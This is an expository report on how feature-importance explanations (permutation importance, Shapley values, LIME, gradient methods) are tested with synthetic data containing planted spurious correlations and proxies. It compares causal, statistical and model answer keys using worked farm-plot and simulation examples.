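# Testing feature-importance explanations with planted spurious correlations and interaction-driven proxies

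## What feature-importance explanations are and how planted data tests them

Feature importance is a number meant to show how much each input counts in a model's predictions. People compute these numbers to check a model before they rely on it, to look for new associations in scientific data, or to find out what a loan applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss all of these uses in *Explainable AI needs formalization* and doubt that current methods serve them. The many formulas for importance often disagree, and ordinary data provides no correct answer to compare them against. One remedy is to generate artificial data. A researcher writes the equations that produce the outcome, plants features that look useful but play no part in those equations, trains a model on the resulting data, and checks which inputs the explanation marks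 as important.

### A model and its explanation

Four imaginary farm plots will serve as data.

| Plot | Rain (cm per week) | Fertiliser (bags) | Umbrellas sold nearby (per week) | Yield (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 30 | 8 |

Rain, fertiliser and umbrella sales are the features, and yield is the outcome. A model is a function that turns features into a prediction of the outcome. To train it, a program adjusts the function's parameters until the predictions come close to the recorded outcomes. Training could produce the "rain model", 2 × rain + fertiliser, which fits all four rows exactly. It could just as well produce the "umbrella model", 0.2 × umbrellas + fertiliser, because umbrella sales rise in step with rain.

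These two functions are simple enough to read directly, but a neural network or a collection of several hundred decision trees is not, so people use importance scores to help explain it. A local explanation covers a single prediction. For example, the rain model predicts 8 tonnes for plot D, 3 more than its average prediction of 5, and a local explanation might attribute 2 of those 3 extra tonnes to rain, 1 to fertiliser and none to umbrellas. For plot C, which got no fertiliser, the scores are +2 for rain and −1 for fertiliser. A global explanation gives each feature one number for the whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters globally may be unimportant for a particular case, and vice versa.

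### How the main methods compute importance

The oldest kind of score is the coefficient of a linear model. In f(x) = b + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ, the coefficient βⱼ is the change in the prediction when feature j rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. The coefficient depends on the feature's unit of measurement, so rain has a coefficient of 2 in one model and umbrellas have 0.2 in the other, although both features change the predictions by the same amount over these plots.

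A decision tree predicts by repeatedly splitting the data, for example on whether rain exceeds 2 cm. A feature's impurity importance is the total reduction in the outcome's variance from splits on that feature, Σ p(A)·Δ(A), where A ranges over the branching points that split on the feature, p(A) is the share of observations that reach A, and Δ(A) is the drop in variance there. The four yields have a variance of 5. A split on rain removes 4 of it, and later splits on fertiliser remove the remaining 1. A split on umbrellas would have removed the same 4, so a tie-break determines whether rain or umbrellas gets the credit. Scornet (2020), in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression*, proved that the measure decomposes the outcome's variance cleanly when features are independent and do not interact, and regards importance as ill-defined otherwise.

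Permutation importance works with any model. It shuffles one feature's column and records how much the error grows:

PIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

Here L is a loss such as squared error, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled column and X₋ⱼ is the other features. In the rain model, shuffling rain raises the average squared error by 8, shuffling fertiliser raises it by 2, and shuffling umbrellas changes nothing. Shuffling also creates rows that never occur, such as a dry plot next to a town that bought 30 umbrellas. Conditional permutation importance avoids such rows. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes it as drawing the replacement value from the distribution of the feature given all the others. In the farm table, umbrella sales determine rain exactly, so the replacement equals the original and the importance of rain drops from 8 to 0. Both numbers are calculated correctly,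 but the first measures how much this model relies on the rain column, and the second measures how much the column adds once the other columns are available.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Applied to a model with M features, the method reveals the features one at a time and averages each feature's contribution over all M! orders:

φᵢ = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

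S is the set of features revealed before feature i, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the widely used SHAP method, which is based on this formula. The SHAP values for a prediction add up to the difference between that prediction and the average prediction.

"Expected" can be defined in two ways. The interventional version fills in the hidden features independently of the known ones. For a linear model this gives βᵢ(xᵢ − mean of xᵢ), which produces the 2, 1 and 0 for plot D above. The conditional version fills them in according to their correlations. Umbrella sales then indicate rain, so the two share the credit and plot D gets 1, 1 and 1. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally but approximated it by assuming independent features. Chen, Janizek and colleagues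 (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, therefore treat the two versions as separate tools, and note that the conditional version can credit a feature the model never uses. The drawback of the interventional version is that it evaluates the model on impossible inputs.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, approximates the model near one case with a simpler model. It generates altered copies of the case, collects the model's predictions for them, and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. It then fits a short linear formula g to the results by minimising L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). The first term measures how poorly g matches the model f in the neighbourhood π, and the second penalises complexity. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If the model is strongly nonlinear even within that neighbourhood, there may be no linear formula that describes it well.

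Gradient methods need access to the model's internals and are common for neural networks. A saliency score is the absolute slope |∂f/∂xⱼ| at the input being explained, and gradient × input multiplies the signed slope by the feature's value. Both can assign zero to an important feature where the output has flattened out, which *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) calls gradient saturation. Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, states that it does not address interactions between features.

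### Why real data cannot settle the matter

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who wants to know what drives daily bicycle rentals. She has 731 days of records with 12 features, and a model that explains 90% of the variance in held-out data. She ranks the features by permutation importance, then by leave-one-covariate-out, which retrains the model without a feature and measures the loss in accuracy. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records appear in the top six of both rankings, but in different orders. She can't tell from the data which order is right, because the process that generates bicycle rentals is what she is trying to learn.

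Asking an expert which ranking looks sensible is an unreliable test, because a model and an expert can reach the same prediction using different evidence. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre, where the centre stamps its images with a small timestamp. If the model uses the timestamp, a radiologist could dismiss a correct explanation that highlights it and approve a wrong one that highlights the tumour. The hospital could test for the timestamp directly if it knew about it, but explanations are supposed to reveal artefacts nobody knows about.

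Deleting the top-ranked features and measuring the change in the model's performance can miss features the model uses, although this check looks more objective. Zhou and colleagues give two counterexamples. If a model outputs "yes" when either of two inputs is active, and both are, deleting the first changes nothing, so that input appears useless. And if a model relies on one feature but a retrained model does equally well with another, the check wrongly rejects the first. In the farm table, for example, deleting rain and retraining produces the umbrella model, which is just as accurate. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, add that removing a feature from natural data usually means substituting an estimated value, which may produce an input unlike anything in training. They cite a review that found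 more than 400 metrics for judging explanations, which I take as a sign that no metric has won general acceptance.

### The vocabulary of planted data

A generator is the program or set of equations that produces synthetic features and outcomes. Suppose it draws rain and fertiliser at random, sets umbrella sales to 10 × rain, and sets yield to 2 × rain + fertiliser. Rain and fertiliser are then the true drivers, the features the generator uses to produce the outcome.

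Umbrella sales are a spurious feature because they correlate with yield in the training data without affecting it, so the correlation can vanish elsewhere. In a dry week when tourists buy 30 umbrellas for shade, the umbrella model overestimates the yield by 4 tonnes. With natural data, people disagree about which correlations are spurious. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) describes the causal criterion, which counts a correlation as genuine if changing one variable changes the other. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines spurious correlations relative to the task. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to recognise waterbirds by their bodies, but relevant if it is to sort birds by habitat. Using a generator removes most of this disagreement, because anyone can change umbrella sales in the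 equations and see that yield stays the same.

A proxy is a feature that is not a driver but carries information a model can use in place of one. Umbrella sales are both a proxy for rain and a spurious feature. "Proxy" describes what a model can do with the feature, while "spurious" describes how the feature relates to the outcome.

Features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of another, as it would if fertiliser helped only on wet plots. The extreme case is a pure interaction, in which no feature predicts anything alone. Ewald and colleagues use two coin flips and an outcome that is 1 when exactly one coin shows heads: either coin by itself leaves the outcome at fifty-fifty, and both together determine it. Proxies can work this way too. Imagine a rain gauge that someone has wired backwards on half of the farms, so that it reads "wet" in dry weather. The reading alone carries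 no information about rain, but together with the wiring it gives the rain exactly, which makes it an interaction-driven proxy. (A feature can also help a model without standing in for a driver, by removing noise from another feature; statisticians call this a suppressor variable.)

In fairness research, a "proxy" is a feature that reveals a protected attribute such as race. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) discusses features such as ZIP codes and surnames, from which a lender's model could recreate such an attribute, and distinguishes simple proxies from complex ones, where several features reveal the attribute together. The complex kind is somewhat like the rain gauge, but in this report a proxy always stands in for a driver of the outcome, whether or not a protected attribute is involved.

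### The test as a chain

In a test with planted features, researchers write a generator, use it to produce data, train a model on the data, explain the model, and score the explanation. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, organise their benchmark in much the same way. They stress that writing the generator also lets researchers compute the exact distribution of some features given others, which they can only estimate on real data. Conditional Shapley values and several scoring rules require this distribution. The drawback is that synthetic data are less realistic.

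The score measures how well the explanation matches an answer key. Zhou and colleagues use the share of total attribution that falls on features in the key, which is Σ|sᵢ| over those features divided by Σ|sᵢ| over all features. When an explanation selects a set of features without assigning them attribution values, they use precision (the fraction of selected features that are in the key) and recall (the fraction of the key that the explanation selected).

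It is tempting to read a bad score as a verdict on the explanation method. Any link can produce one:

- If the generator makes umbrella sales an exact copy of rain, no training procedure has grounds for preferring rain.
- In a small sample, an unrelated feature can line up with the outcome by luck.
- A model may fail to learn a real association, and Ewald and colleagues show that permutation importance can then be zero for a feature that matters. Or training may produce the umbrella model, in which case an explanation that credits umbrellas is accurate and still fails against a key that lists rain.
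- The explanation may be a poor estimate of its own target, for instance because the software assumed normally distributed features when it filled in hidden values.
- The scoring rule may penalise a method for doing what its definition requires. With rain and fertiliser as the key, interventional Shapley values for plot D put 100% of the attribution on the drivers and conditional ones put 67% there, although both are computed correctly from the same model.

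Good scores can also be misleading. If the model relies on umbrellas and a faulty method points to rain, the two errors offset each other and the method passes. Whether it should pass depends on whether the answer key is meant to list the drivers in the generator or the features the trained model relies on.

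## Which features count as the correct answer

Researchers who plant features use different standards for a correct explanation. Some check it against the equations that produced the data, some against the associations in the data, and some against the behaviour of the trained model. The first two standards are versions of data ground truth, and the third is model ground truth. The three often agree, but they disagree when the model has learned a shortcut.

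### Three answer keys

The causal key lists the true drivers, which for the farm plots are rain and fertiliser. The researcher fixes this key before any model exists, so training cannot change it.

The statistical key lists every feature that is informative about the outcome by itself. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, write it as

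F_dep = {d : X_d and Y are statistically dependent}

Two variables are dependent if knowing the value of one changes the probabilities of the other's values. Umbrella sales belong to this set, along with rain and fertiliser. Wilming and colleagues give two reasons for the definition. First, if an explanation highlights a brain region, readers will assume that the region is related to the disease. Second, researchers can test for dependence on real data, even though they usually don't know the equations that generated it.

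The model key lists the features that alter the model's output when changed. In a linear model, these are the features with non-zero coefficients. Wilming and colleagues call this set F_model and decline to define it precisely for more complex models.

Suppose training has produced the umbrella model, 0.2 × umbrellas + fertiliser, which has learned a planted shortcut. For plot D, interventional Shapley values give umbrellas 2, fertiliser 1 and rain 0. These values are computed without error, but only a third of the attribution goes to features in the causal key, while all of it goes to features in the model key.

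All of the credit also falls within the statistical key, because umbrella sales correlate with yield. F_dep contains every planted spurious correlate by definition, so a benchmark built on it cannot penalise an explanation for crediting one, which is a serious limitation for the tests discussed here. Wilming and colleagues were testing for a different error, credit for features with no association with the outcome, and they describe F_dep as a superset of what a method might reasonably pick out.

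A model can also use different features from those in the causal key without relying on a shortcut. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a synthetic image task whose designers intended a network to use objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so its accuracy did not show which of the intended features it used. An explanation that leaves out the centre is faithful to this network but incomplete by the designers' key.

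The causal key has a problem of its own when the outcome comes first and produces the features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, simulate a blood test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast against instructions:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Neither glucose nor carbohydrate intake causes diabetes, so an answer key that lists only causal features would be empty, even though glucose is informative. Carbohydrate intake is independent of diabetes, but a good model uses it to interpret the glucose reading. With the paper's settings (15% of patients diabetic, noise with a standard deviation of 10), a glucose reading of 139 means about a 91% chance of diabetes after a breakfast with 60 units of carbohydrate, and less than 1% after one with 110.

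| Data | Model | Causal key | Statistical key | Model key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm plots | Rain model | rain, fertiliser | rain, fertiliser, umbrellas | rain, fertiliser |
| Farm plots | Umbrella model | rain, fertiliser | rain, fertiliser, umbrellas | umbrellas, fertiliser |
| Diabetes test | Best possible | none | glucose | glucose, carbohydrate |

Many benchmarks, including that of Wilming and colleagues, draw the outcome first and then build the features from it, so their designers can't apply the causal key strictly. They instead count as correct any feature that the equations link directly to the outcome, in either direction. Wilming and colleagues expect this structural definition to coincide with F_dep in most cases. They acknowledge that cancellation can hide a structural link from any test of single features but consider such cases irrelevant in practice, although researchers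 create them deliberately when they plant interaction-driven proxies.

### Which question each key answers

A developer needs the model key to drop unused columns or to check whether an X-ray classifier relies on the hospital's stamp.

Haufe and colleagues argue that the model key is still not enough for debugging. Suppose a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex. It may be using sex to judge the applicant, or to remove sex-related differences from another feature, which makes the output less dependent on sex. The model key is identical in both cases, but a regulator wants to know which one applies. I don't think this is a reason to replace the key, since sex affects the model's output either way, but it limits what a regulator can conclude from a correct explanation.

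The model key is of little use to someone who wants to learn about farming, because whether training produced the rain model or the umbrella model was an accident. The statistical key gives her candidates for further study, and she ultimately hopes to find the causal key.

Someone deciding what to change needs the model key if they want a different prediction and the causal key if they want a different harvest. If a farmer buys ten more umbrellas, the umbrella model's prediction rises by 2 tonnes but the harvest stays the same. Haufe and colleagues warn about confusing the two in intensive care, where an explanation of a mortality model may suggest treatments that would lower the predicted risk without helping the patient.

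Even a person who only wants a different prediction can't tell from the scores whether to raise or lower a feature. Plot C's fertiliser score of −1 in the rain model means that the plot has less fertiliser than average, not that fertiliser lowers the prediction. In a linear model the coefficient shows the direction, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that for a broad class of methods there is no general way to infer it from the scores, because infinitely many pairs of models share the same attribution but respond in arbitrarily different ways when the feature changes.

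### True to the model or true to the data

A long dispute about Shapley values also stems from the choice of answer key. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that Lundberg and Lee's interventional approximation was right and their conditional definition wrong.

Their argument separates the rain that fell on a plot from the number in the rain column. Whatever causes what on the farm, the numbers in the columns cause the program's output. Nobody can make it rain on plot D, but anybody can overwrite the number, and overwriting it leaves the umbrella column alone. To find the effect of setting the features in S to the values x_S, one therefore averages the model over the ordinary joint distribution of the remaining columns:

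v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

This is the interventional version. The conditional version mixes the effect of one input with the effects of inputs correlated with it. Janzing and colleagues show that the conditional version can assign half the credit to an input the function does not use, just because that input is a copy of one it uses.

They back the argument with simulations in which interventional values come much closer to the correct attribution. These simulations can't settle the dispute, because the models are linear and the formula for the "correct" attribution is the same as the formula for the interventional value. A supporter of conditional values would reject that definition of "correct" regardless of the results.

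The main argument for conditional values is that interventional values depend on the model's output for impossible inputs, which training did nothing to make correct. Conditional values use only realistic rows, so they cannot distinguish two models that agree on all such rows. For plot D, the rain model and the umbrella model both get 1, 1 and 1. A farm scientist may like that, because the result doesn't depend on which of the two models training happened to produce. But it rules out conditional values for an auditor who wants to know which column the model uses.

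Chen and colleagues proposed choosing the type of Shapley value according to the application, using interventional values when the explanation should be "true to the model" and conditional values when it should be "true to the data". They tested each type on a separate task.

For the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the platform LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by one kind of Shapley value or the other, then set up to ten of the top features to their averages, one after another. The interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. This result was close to guaranteed, because setting a feature to its average changes the log odds in such a model by exactly the feature's interventional value.

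For the second task, Chen and colleagues planted the correct answer. They took the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random as drivers, and defined the outcome as the sum of the drivers' activity plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 drivers at every position in the ranking, because they gave some credit to drivers that the lasso had dropped.

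When Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated features, interventional values did about as well as conditional values. Spreading the credit helped whether the model or the explanation did it. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

"True to the data" is also a somewhat misleading name for conditional values, because they follow correlations and can credit features that have no effect as readily as features that do. In a linear model of five-year mortality, Chen and colleagues found that conditional values credited body mass index although the model did not include it. They think this could help detect models that depend indirectly on a sensitive feature someone has removed. But if the correct answer is the features that cause the outcome, the same behaviour can count as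 an error, as it does with umbrella sales in the rain model.

Two later proposals use causal knowledge about the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces observing the known features with setting them, and lets the others respond as they would in the real world. Because rain drives umbrella sales and not the reverse, plot D gets 2 for rain, 1 for fertiliser and 0 for umbrellas in the rain model, but 1 for each feature in the umbrella model, where rain affects the prediction through umbrella sales. The scores therefore distinguish the two models while still crediting rain as a source of the prediction in both. Martin and Haufe instead measure how a feature is associated with the outcome while the other features are set by intervention, which gives the diabetic patient's breakfast no credit. Both methods need a causal diagram, which the researcher has for planted data but the analyst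 often lacks for real data.

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate ongoing and adds the practical objection that conditional expectations are hard to estimate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree in general only when the features are independent. They consider the question of which is correct usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for the umbrella sales example. But under either version, any nonzero score is an error for a column of random numbers that is unrelated to everything else and that the model ignores.

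### The key that benchmarks should use

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues face the same choice in designing a benchmark. They distinguish two kinds of ground truth: the features that determine the label in the process that generates the data, and the features that influence the model's predictions, whether or not it has learned the right relationships. They choose the second because they think an explanation should describe how the model arrives at its prediction, even when it relies on a spurious correlation. They criticise earlier benchmarks for tabular data that fixed the important features without reference to the model, because the model may not behave as those benchmarks assume.

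This is the better default for judging an explanation method, because a score against a causal key mixes the model's errors with the explanation's. Researchers can use the causal key once they have shown that the model relies on the drivers and nothing else, because the two keys then list the same features. The causal key is also right for testing a claim about discovery, as with the 40 genes, but the score then measures the model and the explanation together.

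The model key is harder to obtain than the causal key. A researcher can read the causal key off the equations, but must run experiments to find out what a trained network relies on. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues alter one feature at a time and record the change in the output, which is already a simple explanation method.

### A correct set and correct amounts

The keys so far have been lists, but most explanation methods produce numbers. Wilming and colleagues say that ideally one would define the correct score for every feature, but they found this too difficult and instead divided features into important and unimportant ones. Using the generator's coefficients as the correct scores fails for several reasons.

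A coefficient applies everywhere, while a local score belongs to one case. Even in a linear model, a feature with a large coefficient correctly gets an interventional Shapley value of zero in a case where its value is average. If the generator is nonlinear, the coefficients may not even give the right order. One generator that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use labels a row positive when this sum exceeds 0.6:

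0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

The first feature has twice the weight of the second. But the sine curve flattens as its input approaches 1, so at x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1 a small change in the second feature affects the sum about three times as much as the same change in the first.

A coefficient also need not match the strength of an association. In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) generate an outcome as a weighted sum of the squares of five features, with weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. Every feature has zero covariance with the outcome, because a value and its negative have the same effect. A linear fit on the feature with weight 6 explained about 0.4% of the variance. The four features with nonzero weights belong to F_dep, but a researcher who tested for dependence with ordinary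 correlation would miss all of them.

Interactions are harder still, because there may be no single right way to divide a joint effect. If yield is rain × fertiliser, a plot with 3 cm of rain and 2 bags of fertiliser yields 6. Setting either feature to zero reduces the yield to zero, so deletion gives each feature 6. Shapley values with a zero baseline give each 3. The slopes are 2 for rain and 3 for fertiliser. The generator's only coefficient is 1, which doesn't determine which of these answers is correct. All three methods identify both features as important, so they would all pass if the answer key listed only which features matter.

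An answer key that grades features by importance has to come from some formula, and that formula favors methods that resemble it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues score tabular features by lowering each one by a small step, which is close to measuring a slope. As this would suggest, the plain gradient scored best in that part of their benchmark.

Criteria that score a set of features against the model's behaviour can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examine two common ones. Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and rates a set higher when the model's score drops less. Comprehensiveness deletes the selected features and rates a set higher when the score drops more. For example, a lender's model might give 1.0 to an applicant with both savings and a guarantor, 0.6 to one with a high income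 but not that pair, and 0 to anyone else. An applicant with all three features would score 1.0.

| Explanation | Drop when only this feature remains | Drop when only this feature is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.4 | 0 |
| Savings | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The explanation that names income scores better on sufficiency, while the one that names savings scores better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two criteria can rank explanations in opposite orders, and that each can also conflict in this way with a third criterion, which scores attribution values. They conclude that the choice of criterion must be justified by how people will use the explanation. Their example is the notice that American lenders must send to applicants they turn down, which has to list the principal reasons. The law and the form of the notice determine some, but not all, of the choices in an evaluation.

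## Planting a feature that is correlated with the outcome but does not drive it

Umbrella sales correlate with yield on the farm plots because they track rain, which drives yield. A feature can also correlate with an outcome because an unrecorded cause affects both, because the outcome produced the feature, or because of an accident in how people collected the training data. Researchers who plant a spurious feature must choose one of these arrangements, and the choice determines whether a well-trained model would ignore the feature.

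### Four generators

The software that Burk and colleagues describe, xplainfi, is a package for the statistics language R. It computes importance scores and includes small generators to try them on. One of these plants a correlated copy of a driver. xplainfi's *Simulation Settings for Feature Importance Methods* defines X₁ and X₂ as normal variables with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, adds two independent normal variables X₃ and X₄, and sets

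Y = 2X₁ + X₃ + ε

where the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.2. In a causal diagram, arrows run from X₁ and X₃ to Y. X₂ has a link to X₁ but no arrow to Y, and X₄ stands alone. The correlation with Y works out at 0.80 for X₂ and only 0.45 for X₃, so a ranking by correlation would put the spurious feature ahead of a true driver. But X₂ adds nothing for someone who already knows X₁.

A second generator in the package uses a hidden cause H:

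X₁ = H + ε₁

P = H + ε₂

Y = H + X₁ + I + ε₃

H and I are independent normal variables with variance 1, and each noise term has a standard deviation of 0.5. Arrows run from H to X₁, P and Y, and from X₁ and I to Y. The proxy P has no arrow to Y. By default the package leaves H out of the data, so the best available estimate of H is (4/9)(X₁ + P). The best model is therefore 1.44X₁ + 0.44P + I, in which P has a sizeable coefficient even though it has no effect on Y. More data will not change that, but the coefficient drops to zero if the researcher adds H as a column. An older tutorial for xplainfi, whose version of this generator had one extra feature, shows the same pattern in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The permutation importance of the proxy was 0.20 without H and 0.06 with it.

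Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, put the other two arrangements into a single dataset. Their drivers X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables, and the outcome is 1 with probability

π = σ(1.5X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 2X₁X₂)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The outcome then produces a proxy, a normal variable with variance 1 and a mean of 2 if Y = 1 and −2 if Y = 0. The arrow runs from Y to the proxy, as it would from a disease to a fever. Since Y is partly random, the fever carries information that the drivers lack, and a good model will use it. A rule that looks only at the proxy's sign is right 97.7% of the time.

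Bhasker and colleagues' spurious feature has the same distribution as the proxy in the training data, but at test time it is noise with mean 0 and variance 9. In the diagram, it has one arrow from Y and another from an environment variable that switches off the first arrow. They compare the feature to an artefact of hospital procedure that correlated with the disease only in the training data. A harsher variant would reverse the correlation by swapping the two means at test time.

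A rule that adds the proxy and the spurious feature and predicts from the sign of the sum has a calculated accuracy of 99.8% in training. At test time, its accuracy falls to 74% if the spurious feature's link to the outcome breaks and 50% if the link flips. Bhasker and colleagues report a drop for logistic regression similar to the broken case. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.99 in training to 0.76 at test.

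| Planted feature | Arrows | Does the best model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated copy | Link to a driver, none to Y | No, if the driver is a column |
| Shared hidden cause | Hidden cause to feature and to Y | Yes, unless the cause is a column |
| Product of the outcome | Y to feature | Yes |
| Link that breaks | Y to feature, in training only | Yes in training, no at test |

A correlated copy is the only planted feature that is useless to the best model on the training data. With the other generators, a model that has learned its training data perfectly will rely on the planted feature, and a faithful explanation will credit it. Bhasker and colleagues found that SHAP ranked the spurious feature and the proxy above both drivers for logistic regression and for a neural network with standard safeguards against overfitting. They attribute these rankings to the models rather than to SHAP,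 and the models' drop in performance at test time supports them. A benchmark that used the causal key would instead count the same scores as an error by SHAP.

The remedy is to penalise the network during training for relying on features that a causal discovery algorithm does not identify as likely causes. With this penalty, SHAP ranked the drivers first, but the network's test F1 was 0.81, the same as with no safeguard. The penalty had suppressed the proxy along with the spurious feature, although the proxy still predicted the outcome at test time and would have given about 98% accuracy by itself.

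### Two models of the same data

The driver model, 2X₁ + X₃, uses only the features that drive Y, while the mixed model, X₁ + X₂ + X₃, moves half of X₁'s weight to its correlated copy, X₂. The driver model's only error is the noise, ε, so it explains 99.2% of the variance of Y. The mixed model's error is X₁ − X₂ + ε. Since X₁ − X₂ has a variance of only 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2, the mixed model still explains 95.2%.

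Replacing X₁ with its shuffled copy X̃₁ in the driver model changes the error to 2(X₁ − X̃₁) + ε. The shuffled copy has variance 1 and is unrelated to the other variables, so X₁ − X̃₁ has variance 2 and the mean squared error rises by 4 × 2 = 8. This increase is the permutation importance of X₁. Shuffling X₂ has no effect because the driver model does not use it.

In the mixed model, shuffling X₁ turns the error into 2X₁ − X₂ − X̃₁ + ε. Without the noise, its variance is 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) + 1 = 2.4. The variance was 0.2 before shuffling, so the importance of X₁ is 2.2. Shuffling X₂ turns the error into X₁ − X̃₂ + ε, which has a variance of 2 without the noise, so the importance of X₂ is 1.8.

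The conditional Shapley value of X₂ in the driver model is its average effect on the expected prediction over all orders of adding the features. Adding X₂ before X₁ changes the expected prediction by 2 × 0.9 × x₂ = 1.8x₂, and adding it after X₁ changes nothing. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so X₂ gets 0.9x₂ even though the model ignores it. X₁ gets the rest, 2x₁ − 0.9x₂.

| Score | Driver model: X₁ | Driver model: X₂ | Mixed model: X₁ | Mixed model: X₂ |
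|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 8 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 1.52 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Interventional Shapley value at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley value at x₁ = x₂ = 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Conditional permutation importance assigns X₂ zero importance in both models, even the one that gives it as much weight as X₁. The replacement values have the same relation to X₁ as the originals, and Y is related to X₂ only through X₁, so the altered rows are statistically identical to real ones. The expected error on new data therefore stays the same for any model, and the method cannot show whether a particular model has picked up a spurious copy.

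On this generator, permutation importance is high for X₂ if the model has put weight on X₂, and it is zero for the driver model at any correlation. The overview table in xplainfi's documentation describes it as "High for spurious x2". The older xplainfi tutorial wrongly explains that shuffling X₂ destroys information about X₁, when shuffling X₂ leaves the X₁ column intact.

Even the tutorial's numbers fit the claim poorly. A random forest trained on 1,000 rows from this generator gave permutation importances of 4.84 for X₁, 0.48 for X₂ and 1.48 for X₃, so X₂ scored about a tenth as high as X₁ and a third as high as X₃. A linear model 1.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ + X₃ would give similar values for the correlated pair, 4.65 for X₁ and 0.45 for X₂. Burk and colleagues later used 5,000 rows and a correlation of 0.8, and their forest gave 6.67 to X₁ and 0.15 to X₂. With XGBoost, which builds trees one after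 another to correct earlier errors, the importance of X₂ was close to zero.

### Why shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Shuffling a correlated column creates unrealistic rows. A linear model's predictions for these rows are easy to anticipate because it extends the same straight line to them. A forest or neural network is not constrained by training data on such rows, so its predictions depend on quirks of the training method.

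Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, planted ten features to measure the effect:

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄ + X₅ + 0·X₆ + 0.5X₇ + 0.8X₈ + 1.2X₉ + 1.5X₁₀ + ε

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise is small. All features are independent except X₁ and X₂, whose correlation the researchers could adjust. Both drive the outcome, so the test is whether correlation alone inflates their scores relative to X₃, X₄ and X₅, which have the same coefficient.

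With no correlation and 2,000 rows, a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear regression all ranked the features correctly. With the correlation set to 0.9, the forest and the network ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₃, X₄ and X₅, and often above X₉, which has a larger coefficient. The linear regression still ranked them correctly. This agrees with a theorem in the paper: for a linear model fitted by least squares, permutation importance is 2β² times the feature's variance, whatever the correlations. (The driver model's 8 follows this formula. The mixed model is not a least-squares fit, which is why it gives 2.2 and 1.8 instead of 2 and 2.)

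More data only partly reduced the inflation. Hooker and colleagues lowered the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ to 0.8, which made their correct average rank 4, counting from the least important feature, and tried sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. As the sample grew, the inflation disappeared when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong the average rank fell but never went below 5.

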